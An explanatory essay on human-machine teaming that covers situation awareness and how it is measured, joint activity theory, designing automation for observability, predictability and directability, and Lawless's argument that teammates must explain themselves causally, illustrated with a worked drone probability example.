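# Causal explanation and shared situation awareness in human-machine teams

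## What must a human and a machine know to work as a team?

A human-machine team is one or more people and one or more machines whose actions depend on each other in pursuit of a common task. Examples include a soldier searching a house with a ground robot and an officer watching over a small base with a swarm of surveillance drones. People in such teams need to know what the machine has done, is doing and will do next, and the machine needs to know much the same about them. In *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* (2022), William Lawless of Paine College in Augusta, Georgia, argued that a team can reduce the uncertainty it faces only if its human and machine members can give each other a causal account, even an imperfect one, of past actions, present status and future plans.

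A causal explanation gives the cause of an action or event, and so implies what would have happened if that cause had been different. If a robot reports that it turned back because debris covered the stairs, the soldier can infer that it would have gone up had the stairs been clear. A report that it turned back, with no cause given, doesn't support that inference. Lawless also takes four generally accepted prerequisites for team play from the literature on people and self-driving vehicles: mutual predictability (each can forecast what the other will do), directability (each can change what the other is doing), shared situation awareness, and calibrated trust (trust that matches what the machine can do). Lawless requires causal explanation as well, believing that teammates in different roles perceive different realities and have to reconcile them somehow.

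### Teams and tools

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of scientists that the US Air Force commissioned, gives the example of an infantry soldier, who may depend heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, though nobody would call these things teammates. Teammates are interdependent, meaning that what each should do depends on what the other does. The soldier's route depends on the map, but the map stays the same whatever the soldier does. A robot that takes the upper floor because the soldier has taken the lower one, however, is responding to what the soldier does. The committee's test also excludes some groups of people, such as subordinates who each report to an officer and receive separate orders.

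To be part of a team, an AI system must have its own role, work interdependently with the other members and have some autonomy in how it does its work. It does not have to resemble a person. Rescue crews at the collapsed Surfside apartment building in Florida in 2021 worked with search dogs and drones, neither of which had to search the way a human would. The system also does not need equal standing, and most researchers in the field think a human should be in charge.

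Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the word "teammate" because he thinks it suggests more than designers can deliver. He argues that names such as "supertool" or "active appliance" make it clearer that the machine serves human goals. The National Academies committee conceded that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of being good teammates, but kept the word because it directs attention to what a good teammate would have to do. The label matters little, because the need to know arises from the dependence between the two parties' actions. Two parties can work side by side with too little of this dependence. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Lawless calls the car and its human operator an "inferior team" because each acted independently of the other.

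### Three levels of situation awareness

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call a person's knowledge of their present circumstances "situation awareness". Most of them use Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies adopt. It has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the elements in the environment within some volume of time and space, Level 2 is comprehension of what those elements mean, and Level 3 is projection of their status into the near future.

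For example, the pilot of a single-engine aircraft may see that the oil pressure has dropped and the oil temperature has climbed (level 1), understand that the engine is losing oil (level 2), and expect the engine to stop within minutes, well short of the planned airfield (level 3). Each level can fail separately. A pilot who is busy with the radio may not look at the gauges. A student may read both gauges correctly but not realize what the readings mean together, and even a pilot who understands the leak can misjudge how long the engine will last.

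Lawless's demand for "present status" corresponds roughly to the first two levels, and the demand for "future plans" to the third. Past actions have no level of their own, although the pilot must remember where the needle stood to tell that it has dropped.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, describes a long dispute over whether situation awareness is one thing or just a label for various mental activities. Some researchers locate it in the whole system of people and equipment rather than in individual minds, a view called distributed situation awareness. All 14 reviews nevertheless referred to Endsley's three levels.

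The best reason to keep the concept of situation awareness is that people's awareness partly predicts their performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies from 2000 to 2024, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. The National Academies cite a stronger-sounding result from Endsley's own meta-analysis, with 47 studies in which awareness predicted performance. Critics have objected that this analysis included only statistically significant positive correlations, which would largely guarantee its conclusion. A moderate association therefore seems the safer conclusion. It is also roughly what one would expect, since a pilot can know exactly what is wrong with the engine and still land badly.

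### Whose awareness, and of what

If the pilot has an automated copilot, the pilot can fly while the copilot looks for somewhere to land. The pilot needs the airspeed from second to second, and the copilot needs runway lengths and distances. Neither needs much of the other's detail, but both need to know that the engine is failing and which field they are heading for.

Endsley distinguishes team situation awareness from shared situation awareness. Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness their own responsibilities require. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same awareness of what they both need to know. If the copilot's software has detected the oil leak but the pilot, who must decide whether to land, hasn't heard about it, the team's awareness is poor even though the information is available within the team. Members can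 also share a wrong picture of the situation, as when a pilot and copilot both rely on a broken gauge.

A team can have shared awareness without every member knowing everything. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, designed software that adds teamwork functions to autonomous machines. The machines should work out which information a teammate needs and withhold the rest to avoid overloading anyone. In their surveillance scenario, the drones plan their own flights and choose what to send to the base commander. In normal conditions, the commander has little to do and only limited awareness of events. When the drones detect an anomaly or meet something they cannot handle, the commander has to catch up quickly, often under time pressure. The amount of information that the commander and drones must share can therefore jump within minutes. The National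 Academies list how much shared awareness a human-AI team needs as an open research question.

Situation awareness also differs from a mental model, which is a lasting understanding of how a system or a teammate works. In a 1985 definition quoted by the National Academies, Rouse and Morris wrote that mental models allow people to describe a system's purpose and form, explain its functioning and the states they observe, and predict its future states. The pilot's knowledge that falling oil pressure and rising oil temperature together point to a leak is part of a mental model, and it lasts from one flight to the next. Knowing that the oil pressure is falling now is situation awareness, and the pilot needs the mental model to understand what that reading means. Teammates have a shared mental model when their models of the equipment, the work and each other are consistent.

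The literature does not always distinguish mental models from situation awareness. One chapter of the National Academies review counts the perception of current states as part of a mental model, while the chapter on awareness contrasts fairly static mental models with situation models that need constant updating. The distinction may be blurred partly because more and more of what used to be static now changes. The division of tasks was once fixed, so a person could learn it once. If tasks pass back and forth between person and machine during the work, both have to keep track of who is doing what.

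The machine itself can change too. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a conceptual paper with no experiment, makes this point about AI agents, which use language models to plan and carry out long sequences of actions. A model update, a new tool or accumulated memory can change how the "same" agent behaves from one session to the next, sometimes without the user's knowledge. The user's mental model of the agent can therefore go out of date between sessions, so the user has to keep checking that it is still accurate.

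### What the National Academies say teammates must know

According to the National Academies, both the people and the AI systems in a team need an up-to-date model of three subjects. One is the task environment, which covers the current goals, who is responsible for what, the plans, the progress of each task, and the state or mode of the people and the automation.

A person also needs to know how reliable their AI teammate is in the current situation, which may differ considerably from its average reliability. The system, in turn, may need a model of the person's state. An experiment on remotely piloted aircraft, which the National Academies describe, shows what can go wrong without one. A software teammate could exchange messages with its human colleagues in restricted natural language, but it did not anticipate what information they needed. They had to ask for it, which delayed the processing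 of targets. Over time, the humans adopted the software's habits, and coordination broke down across the team.

Finally, the human and the machine must each know their own state. People who know that they are tired, overloaded or undertrained can pass a task to someone else. An AI system that tracks its own performance and limits could alert a human to step in, or attach accurate confidence levels to its outputs. The committee calls this "AI self-awareness" but does not mean any form of consciousness by it.

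These models must also agree where the work overlaps. The committee expects this to be difficult because people and AI systems take in information through very different senses and sensors, and probably interpret it with quite different mental models. Endsley's later *Supporting Human-AI Teams* groups the information that human-AI teams must share slightly differently, into awareness of the taskwork, the agents and the teamwork.

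The evidence for the three items is uneven. Decades of research support the claim that people need to understand the automation they work with. The claims about what the machine needs to know are closer to forecasts. The National Academies themselves treat as open questions whether an AI system performs better when it knows its operator's state, and whether a system that tracks its own limits coordinates better with people.

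### Measuring awareness

Since awareness is a kind of knowledge, researchers can test it with questions that have right answers. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes a simulation at moments the participant cannot predict and asks about all three levels of awareness: what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Experts with full knowledge of the scenario supply the correct answers.

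*The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, a flight simulator study, illustrates the procedure. Participants answered 38 questions on paper, in six batches of four to eight, during freezes of at most five minutes. They had to turn to the right to write, so that they could not see the flight displays. The researchers added up the correct answers into a single score. Moens and colleagues describe the intended use of SAGAT as analysing answers by level or by question, because a single total can hide the fact that a pilot sees what is happening but cannot predict what will happen next. Random timing also matters. The freezes in this study came after each examination topic, so participants might have learned to expect them.

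The main alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), does not pause the task. Participants receive one question at a time while they work, with the displays still in view, and may delay answering until they have a moment. The experimenter records how quickly and accurately they answer. Measuring speed is sensible because a person who knows where to find a fact quickly may not need to memorize it. But someone with a light workload will also answer sooner, and SPAM scores correlate with workload.

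Moens and colleagues report how often each method detected a difference in awareness that researchers had theoretical reasons to expect, such as one between novices and experts or between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that applied it as intended. SPAM did so in 64% of studies. Some of the expected differences may not have existed, so these figures are better for comparing the two methods than for judging either alone. The evidence is mixed on whether freezing the task, as SAGAT does, is more disruptive. In one review, six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or added to workload, while none of 11 found such an effect for SAGAT. According to other reviews, however, freezes may well affect performance and awareness.

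Asking people to rate their own awareness is easy, but it works badly as a measure. Most studies found no significant correlation between scores on the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, the most common questionnaire of this kind, and answers to factual questions. Self-ratings seem to track confidence and workload instead, and people who have just done well tend to rate their awareness higher, regardless of how aware they were. An operator who feels well informed about what the machine is doing may not be, so a study of human-machine teams that relies only on self-ratings has not measured the operators' awareness.

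Researchers can measure shared awareness by asking several teammates the same questions and comparing their answers. Moens and colleagues cite evidence that shared awareness calculated from SAGAT scores predicts team performance. But a rescue crew or a pilot in a real emergency cannot stop to answer questions. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, studied whether brain signals could replace the questions, using electrical recordings (EEG) from 29 people and infrared measurements of blood flow (fNIRS) from 24. Eye tracking is already widely used, but it can measure only level 1 because it shows where a person looks, not how they interpret what they see.

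A robot trying to infer what its human partner has noticed faces the same difficulty. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) argues for methods that observe the person from outside, without headsets or gaze-tracking glasses. In earlier work in a simulated kitchen, the same researchers represented a person's beliefs as logical statements and tested several ways of predicting how that person would answer questions about the situation.

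## What must teammates be able to predict and redirect?

A pilot can know where the aircraft is without knowing what the autopilot will do next. Mutual predictability and mutual directability are two of the four prerequisites for team play. Both are central to joint activity theory, an influential account of how people coordinate that grew out of research on conversation.

In *Using Language* (1996), the psychologist Herbert Clark treated conversation as one of many joint activities, along with chess games and business deals. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues extended his analysis to relay races, road traffic and high-school football, and then to automation, in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (2004). In their account, an activity is joint if the parties are interdependent and intend to work together. Two researchers who write separate halves of a paper and paste them together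 are only working in parallel.

Joint activity requires that the parties can predict each other, can redirect each other, and have enough common ground (shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions). A relay race needs all three. The waiting runner starts to accelerate before the baton arrives, which only works if the runner can predict when it will come. The incoming runner can make the other reach back just by shouting "stick", because both know what it means.

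### The Basic Compact

These requirements rest on an agreement, usually unspoken, that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. Each party agrees to give up some short-term goals for the joint activity, to watch for misunderstandings and repair them, and to tell the others before dropping out. They have to keep renewing the agreement as they work.

The main example is a convoy of two cars, adapted from the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice knows it and is going somewhere near his house, so he plans to follow her. Once Alice agrees, she has to slow down, stop weaving through traffic and pass up a shorter route that would be hard to follow. If she decides to go somewhere else, she has to let Bob know.

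Researchers disagree about whether a machine can make such an agreement. William Clancey, a computer scientist, argued that real collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets one have a personal project, and that machines should be called assistants. Klein and colleagues sympathised, and wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the compact, but they kept the idea as a guide for designers. This seems reasonable, since some of the compact's duties don't depend on having a mind. For example, software can notify its teammates that it can no longer do its part.

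### How common ground builds up and breaks down

Clark defines a fact as common ground for a group if some basis for it meets three conditions: everyone in the group has information that the basis holds, the basis indicates to everyone that everyone has this information, and the basis indicates the fact. Two people who merely happen to believe the same thing therefore lack common ground. If Clark and his son are looking at a shell on the beach together, the scene in front of them is the basis, because each can see the shell and can see that the other sees it.

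Suppose instead that Clark and his son both believe Clark will be home at six, and each believes the other knows it. Clark left a note that his son never read, and his son left a note that Clark never got. They agree about the time, but neither has good grounds for thinking they share the belief. People can act only on their own beliefs about what is common ground, and they may not discover a mistake until much later.

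Common ground has three parts. The first is what the parties bring to the activity, such as their training, the conventions of their work and what they know of each other's habits. The second is the public events so far, meaning what they have done together since the activity began. A surgeon who joins an operation halfway through needs to know which tissue the team has already cut, because the team cannot undo those cuts. The third is the current state of the activity, which is often visible in the scene, like the positions of the pieces on a chessboard.

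In the convoy, Alice's knowledge of the route belongs to the first part of common ground, the agreement to drive together to the second, and the positions of the two cars to the third. Suppose a friend arranged the convoy, and Bob isn't sure that Alice agreed to it. When he sees her turn down one side street after another, he may conclude that she is lost and give up, leaving her to circle back and look for him. Or Bob may take a wrong turn, and Alice may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off. In each case, one driver sees the other turn and misjudges the reason. Their common ground has a gap in its second part because they never confirmed the agreement to each other.

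Klein and colleagues think that losses of common ground are inevitable, and that teams do better to watch for them than to try to document every assumption. Clark and Brennan (1991) write in *Grounding in communication* that people have to update their common ground "moment by moment". Clark holds that people try to establish things "well enough for current purposes" rather than with certainty, so a nod may be enough for small talk but not for a contract.

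Klein and colleagues consider one kind of breakdown common enough to call fundamental. One person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other doesn't realize they are supposed to know it, so they never ask, and the first person takes the lack of a question as confirmation. In a flight simulation, researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing. The captain suspected a faulty gauge and asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The aircraft was handling badly, but the first officer said no. He was managing to keep it level and assumed that the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel.

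### Surprises in the cockpit

Similar breakdowns occur between people and machines. In 1989 the human factors researcher Earl Wiener reported that the most advanced flight computers often left airline pilots wondering what the automation was doing, why it was doing it and what it would do next. These questions closely match what William Lawless later said teammates must explain to each other.

Klein and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulator study by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. A pilot programs the flight computer for a landing on one runway and enters the altitudes that air traffic control requires at points along the way. The controllers then change the runway. When the pilot enters the new one, the computer deletes all the altitude limits, although they still apply. A human copilot would have known that a change of runway doesn't affect them. The only sign of the deletion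 is the disappearance of two indications from the displays. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened. Of the 14 who noticed, 12 did so too late to keep the aircraft within the limits.

The computer worked as designed, and a pilot who knew the rule could have predicted what it did. But the pilots assumed it worked differently, and the displays gave them little chance to discover their mistake. The deletion, unlike the new runway, was not part of what Clark calls common ground.

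Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. If ice makes one wing lose lift, an autopilot can hold the aircraft steady by moving the controls the other way. The crew may feel nothing unusual until the autopilot can no longer correct the problem, and then they have to take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly.

Something like this happened on 9 January 1997 to Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer 120 turboprop approaching Detroit. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 1998 accident report that a thin, rough layer of ice had built up on the aircraft. The autopilot was flying a left turn at low speed. When the bank became too steep, the autopilot turned the control wheel to the right, and when that failed to correct the bank, it disconnected automatically. The aircraft rolled out of control and crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board.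 The board concluded that pilots flying by hand would probably have felt the unusual force needed on the wheel and had a chance to respond. However, its statement of probable cause centred on the Federal Aviation Administration, which had failed to set adequate standards for flight in icing conditions and to require adequate minimum airspeeds.

An alarm could sound when the autopilot is working unusually hard, but its threshold is difficult to set. With a fixed threshold, the alarm will often sound when nothing is wrong, or sound so late that the crew has little time left. A good human copilot would mention the problem early, in a tone that matched its seriousness.

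### Designing for observation, prediction and direction

In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) reduced the human partner's needs to observability and directability. Observability means that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next, relative to the state of the process it controls. Directability means that they can easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene. Christoffersen and Woods also argued that many accidents blamed on human error look different on closer inspection, because people's resourcefulness is often all that keeps systems with uncommunicative machines working.

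Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, added predictability and made all three run in both directions. If a person needs to know a robot's status, the robot must be able to report it, and if the person can help with navigation, the robot's software must be able to accept the help. They connected their approach to ten challenges that Klein, Woods and others had set for designers in 2004. To be a team player, on that list, a machine must:

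- enter into a Basic Compact
- model what the other participants intend and are doing
- be predictable, and predict others
- accept direction
- reveal its own status and intentions
- interpret its teammates' signals
- negotiate goals
- plan collaboratively
- help to manage attention
- help to keep down the cost of coordinating

The list is hard to design from directly, because an engineer who reads that a robot should reveal its intentions still doesn't know which ones to reveal, or to whom. Johnson and colleagues address this with a table. The designer breaks a task into steps and judges, for each step, how well one party could do it alone and what another could contribute. Help is required if the first party can't do the step without it, and optional if it only makes the work faster or more reliable. Each form of help the designer decides to support has its own requirements.

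A robot may be able to steer around obstacles but not always tell whether one is passable. A person could help by looking at a picture of the obstacle. For this to work, the person must be able to see the obstacle (observability), count on the robot to ask before it proceeds (predictability), and change what the robot does by answering (directability).

Johnson's team used the method for a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which operators remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot. One task was to pick up a hose. The table below condenses part of the team's analysis.

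| Step | Robot alone | What the operator can add | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep balance while walking | Has to manage alone | Very little, since signals take at least half a second | Reliable walking software |
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Required help | Operator sees the camera picture and marks the hose's position for the robot |
| Position the hand | Can do it, but not reliably | Optional help that improves reliability | Operator sees the planned arm position before the arm moves, and can change it |
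| Check the grip | Cannot do it | Required help | Operator can view the hand from any angle and stop the robot before the next step |

The last row reflects what the team learned from trying to automate the grasp. Their first script played back a recorded sequence of movements. It failed repeatedly because the robot couldn't tell whether it was holding the hose and the operator had no chance to check. Showing each step in advance helped, but the operator still had to start again after a failure. Finally, the team let the operator pause, change, repeat or skip any step. Over five runs of the hose task in the competition, they used 50 scripts, half of which ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered from every failure.

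The team placed first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. That result doesn't show how much the method contributed, because the teams differed in many other ways, including how well their robots walked. The details of the runs are better evidence. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a virtual arm that showed in advance whether the real one could reach a position. The other 1% controlled individual joints, which was more laborious, but three of the five runs would have failed without it.

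Other designers have taken up the same ideas. MITRE's *Human Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* uses observability, predictability, directability and common ground as topics for interviews with the experts whose work a new system will support. In 2017, Marcel Walch and others at Ulm University proposed, for cars, the four prerequisites that Lawless later adopted. Walch's group drew them from earlier research, according to the review *How to Design Human-Vehicle Cooperation for Automated Driving* (2024). Calibrated trust is the one prerequisite that joint activity theory did not include, and it matters because a driver who relies on the car too much will not check what it proposes.

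*Cooperative Overtaking* (Walch, Woide and colleagues, 2019), a later simulator study, illustrates these requirements on the road. An automated car is stuck behind a slower one that blocks its sensors, so it can't detect oncoming traffic. It prompts the driver to approve overtaking. The driver looks and touches a button, and the car steers. A display shows the car ahead and the progress of the manoeuvre. Both the driver and the automated car can cancel until it has reached the other lane. If the car detects oncoming traffic, it overrides the driver, plays a sound and gives the reason.

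The 32 participants, who did a memory task on the screen until the car prompted them for help, preferred this to overtaking manually. They cancelled faster by releasing a held button than by pressing it a second time. Most checked the traffic before approving, but in more complex situations they paid less attention to the traffic behind them, which the display didn't show. The design let drivers direct the car without ensuring that they knew enough to do it well.

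### Movements that reveal a goal

Teammates can convey some of this information through their actions instead of a display or a sentence. A driver who pumps the brakes before slowing down, for example, warns the car behind. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013) that a robot's movements can inform observers in two ways. Motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect that path, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly work it out from the path. Johnson and colleagues mention the distinction but use "predictability" for both.

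The mathematics starts from a cost, C, for each path, which is lower for paths that people regard as more efficient. An observer who knows the goal expects the cheapest path to it, so the predictability of a path falls as its cost rises:

predictability(path) = exp(−C(path))

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason backwards from the part of the path that the robot has completed. The probability of a goal G is

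P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − C(best path from here to G)) / exp(−C(best path from the start to G))

where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. In other words, a goal is likely if the robot's path makes sense as a way of getting there. It becomes less likely the more of a detour the path would be. The legibility of the whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early part:

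legibility(path) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

where T is the time at which the movement ends.

Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. The best path to either cup has a cost of 9, and an observer thinks each cup is equally likely to be the goal. If the arm goes straight, then halfway there the path so far has a cost of 4.5, and the best remaining path has a cost of 4.5 to the right cup and 5 to the left. The formula gives the right cup a probability of about 62%. If the arm swings out to the right instead, the path so far might have a cost of 6, with 5 still to go to the right cup and 7 to the left. The right cup's probability is then about 88%, but the whole movement has a cost of 11. The second path is more legible but less predictable, because someone who already knew the goal would have expected the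 arm to go straight.

Whether a detour helps depends on what the partner already knows. If the partner has just asked for the right-hand cup, a detour only slows the robot down and may puzzle them. But if they are about to reach for a cup, they can see from the detour which one to leave. A movement can reveal the robot's goal, but it reveals much less about why the robot chose that goal.

### Adaptable machines are harder to predict

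The requirements of joint activity also conflict with each other. Good teammates adapt to each other, but Klein and colleagues point out that a more adaptable machine is less predictable. They think that the more a system takes the initiative in adapting to its operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adapt in return, because the changes are confusing. They argue for this without testing it, but it is plausible. For example, a pilot who has learned to compensate for an autopilot's habits gains nothing if the autopilot changes them in response.

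One partial solution is to let the machine adapt only within limits that people can understand. Klein and colleagues describe "policies", rules that software enforces from outside the machine agent so that even a faulty agent can't exempt itself. People can change the rules as their view of the agent's competence changes. This makes the agent predictable in the respects that people care about most and leaves it free to adapt in others. But if the rules adjust automatically, the agent becomes hard to predict again.

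AI agents built on language models have made the problem more pressing, because they can do a far wider range of things than a flight computer. They have also made some of the older examples outdated. In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought a navigation service couldn't find a traveller the "least confusing" route, because this depends on what the traveller already knows and which landmarks they would recognise. A language model can prompt the traveller for that information.

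In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Omar Shaikh, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues studied conversation logs and found that language models were three times less likely than people to initiate clarification and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests. Early failures to establish common ground also predicted later breakdowns in the conversation. The models are now old, so the exact ratios may no longer hold. But the logs show the pattern that Klein and colleagues called fundamental, in which one party assumes the other understands what it means and neither checks.

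Work on directing agents has gone further. *Magentic-UI* (2025), by Mozannar, Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a prototype for agents that use the web. The user can edit the agent's plan before it starts, interrupt it or take over the browser, and the agent needs approval for actions that may be hard to undo. These features resemble the scripts of Johnson's team, which the operator could inspect and change at any step. Predicting the agent is harder, since its behaviour can change between sessions. Approval is a weak safeguard if the user can't foresee an action's consequences, or approves it without looking, as some of Walch's drivers did when they didn't check the traffic behind them.

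## Why would teammates have to explain themselves in causal terms?

A teammate can be predictable and easy to redirect without giving reasons. The relay runner who shouts "stick" doesn't say why, and none of the ten challenges that Klein, Woods and others set for designers mentions causes. William Lawless's demand for causal explanation goes further than joint activity theory, so it needs a separate argument.

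Lawless never sets that argument out in full. Pieced together from several articles, with the gaps filled in, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Teammates in different roles see different parts of the situation.
2. None of them can settle alone what situation the team is in.
3. To act together anyway, each must predict what the others would do if conditions changed.
4. Such a prediction concerns the effect of a change (an intervention) or what would have happened in other circumstances (a counterfactual).
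5. Knowing which things have tended to occur together doesn't answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals.
6. Teammates therefore have to tell each other the causes of what they do.

Lawless states the two premises about roles and the conclusion. The link through prediction has to come from joint activity theory, and the claims about interventions and correlations have to come from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA whom Lawless cites. Lawless writes that correlation is not causation, but as a criticism of social science data, not as a reason why teammates should explain themselves.

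The conclusion grew stronger over time. Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and Human-Machine Teams*, only asked whether machines could learn to explain a situation to people by reasoning about causes. Lawless (2020), in *Quantum-Like Interdependence Theory Advances Autonomous Human–Machine Teams (A-HMTs)*, wrote that people and machines must be able to explain their past actions and future plans to each other in causal terms. The 2022 version added present status and allowed teammates to "debate with" each other instead of explaining.

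### How strong are the premises about roles?

*Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* illustrates separate roles with a small restaurant that has a waiter, a cashier and a cook. Each attends to different things and so has a different picture of the evening. Lawless compares these pictures to the two readings of a drawing that a viewer can see as two faces or as a candlestick, but never as both at once.

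If the cook's and the waiter's views excluded each other, as this comparison implies, the waiter couldn't understand the cook's explanation either. The argument needs only an ordinary gap in information that one sentence can close. For example, the cook might know that the oven has broken when the waiter doesn't.

The premise that no teammate can work out the situation alone is also too strong as a general rule, since a drone with a clear view of a threat may not need a teammate to confirm it. Lawless supports the premise with the 2018 Uber crash, which investigators took more than a year to explain. But finding out why an accident happened is usually harder than knowing enough to act.

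One of the 2020 case studies supports the argument better. On 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* was overtaking a tanker in the crowded Singapore Strait when the sailors on watch thought they had lost steering. The National Transportation Safety Board found that they had unwittingly transferred control of the steering from the helm to another station, the lee helm. While the crew tried to regain control, the ship turned to port and hit the tanker, and ten sailors died. A steering failure and a transfer of control can look the same to the person at the helm, but they call for different remedies, so the crew had to know the cause to choose between them. Lawless instead concludes that the crew stopped dividing its attention between steering and navigation.

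Neither of the works that Lawless cites for the causal part of the claim is about teams. One is a 2002 article by Pearl, which Lawless and colleagues quote for its warning that AI researchers must build machines that make sense of their surroundings. The other is Pearl and Mackenzie's 2018 newspaper essay, *AI Can't Reason Why*. Its closest example to teamwork is an imagined person asking a self-driving car why it honked. Pearl and Mackenzie present the car's ability to answer as a benefit of giving a machine a causal model, but they don't argue that the person and the car would fail to work together without such explanations.

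Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018) reported that Pearl expected causal reasoning to help machines communicate with humans. This gives Lawless some support, but saying that causal reasoning would help is a weaker claim than saying it is necessary.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl and Mackenzie place causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest rung, association (seeing), concerns what you can infer from one observation about another. The second, intervention (doing), concerns what will happen if you change something. The top rung, the counterfactual (imagining), concerns what would have happened if you had acted differently.

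A program that sets prices for a drugstore illustrates the difference between seeing and doing. In the store's records, changes in the price of toothpaste haven't correlated with changes in sales, so the program recommends a higher price. A month later, sales have dropped. The previous manager had varied prices only when competitors did, so customers had nothing to gain by going elsewhere. The records were accurate, but the program couldn't use them to predict what would happen if only this store raised its price.

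A structural causal model is a way of writing down the missing information. It has three parts:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- the other variables, which the model explains
- one equation for each of these other variables, which gives its value in terms of its causes

The equations run only from cause to effect. If rain makes the grass wet, the model calculates the state of the grass from the weather. Adding probabilities for the background variables lets the model represent uncertainty.

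Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention. To work out the effect of do(X = x), you delete the equation for X, set X to x, and leave the other equations unchanged. If you water the grass with a hose, for example, you set "grass wet" to true and cut its link to the weather, so the wet grass is no longer evidence of rain.

### A drone that turns back

Suppose an operator sends a drone along a valley. It returns early if its battery runs low or if it meets a threat. A low battery has a probability of 0.2 and a threat has a probability of 0.1, and the two are independent. The model has one equation:

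return = (battery low) or (threat)

The drone completes its flight only if neither occurs, so the probability of an early return is

P(return) = 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28

Now the operator sees the drone come back and hears nothing more. A threat always causes a return, so its probability is now

P(threat | return) = 0.1 / 0.28 ≈ 0.36

The operator is thinking of sending a second drone the same way. It has its own battery, with the same 0.2 chance of running low, but it would meet the same threat if there is one. It will therefore return if there is a threat, and otherwise only if its own battery runs low:

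P(second returns | first returned) ≈ 0.36 + (0.64 × 0.2) ≈ 0.49

With nearly even odds, the operator can't plan much. A few words from the first drone would change that, as the table shows.

| What the operator knows about the first drone | Probability of a threat | Probability that the second drone returns |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| It returned | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| It returned with a low battery, and there was no threat | 0 | 0.20 |
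| It returned with a low battery, and nobody knows about threats | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| It returned and there was a threat | 1 | 1 |
| A colleague ordered it back | 0.10 | 0.28 |

A low battery on its own lowers the probability of a threat from 0.36 to 0.10, because it is enough to explain the return. But the operator's estimate for the second drone falls to 0.20 only if the operator learns that the valley is clear.

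The last row shows the effect of the do-operator. When a colleague orders the drone back, the order replaces the equation for "return", so the return provides no information about threats. P(threat | do(return)) is 0.10, while P(threat | return) is 0.36. An operator who sees the drone arrive and doesn't know about the order will suspect a threat that nobody has evidence for. People's unexplained actions can mislead their teammates just as a machine's can.

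The operator can also ask a counterfactual question, such as whether the first drone would have returned if its battery had been fully charged. Given that the drone did return, there is a 0.64 probability that it had only a low battery, 0.29 that it faced only a threat, and 0.07 that both were true. The operator then changes the battery to "charged" in all three cases and works out what the drone would have done. It still returns in the two cases with a threat, so the probability that it would have returned is about 0.36. If the drone has reported a low battery and no threat, that probability is 0, meaning that it would certainly have flown on.

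Good records can give an operator the right forecast without a causal model, as long as the next flight is like the previous ones. Suppose the operator has logs of thousands of pairs of drones sent down valleys. If the second drone returned in 49% of cases in which the first did, and in 20% of cases in which it didn't, the operator can use those rates to estimate the second drone's chance of returning on the next flight.

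Correlations are not enough to predict what happens when someone intervenes. The logs are consistent with both drones responding to the same threat, but they are equally consistent with the second drone sometimes copying the first. Suppose the operator orders the first drone home. If both drones respond to threats, the probability that the second returns stays at 0.28. If the second sometimes copies the first, the probability rises to 0.49. More logs of this kind can't show which explanation is right, because both predict exactly the same logs. The claim that correlations don't determine the effects of interventions is therefore correct, and it is the strongest step in the argument.

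### What does the word "because" add?

The drone's message greatly improved the operator's forecast. This seems to support Lawless, but the message, "battery low, no threat", only lists two facts and doesn't say why the drone returned. The operator inferred the cause from a rule they already knew, that the drone returns if its battery is low or it meets a threat. If the drone had said "I returned because my battery was low, and there was no threat", every figure would have been the same.

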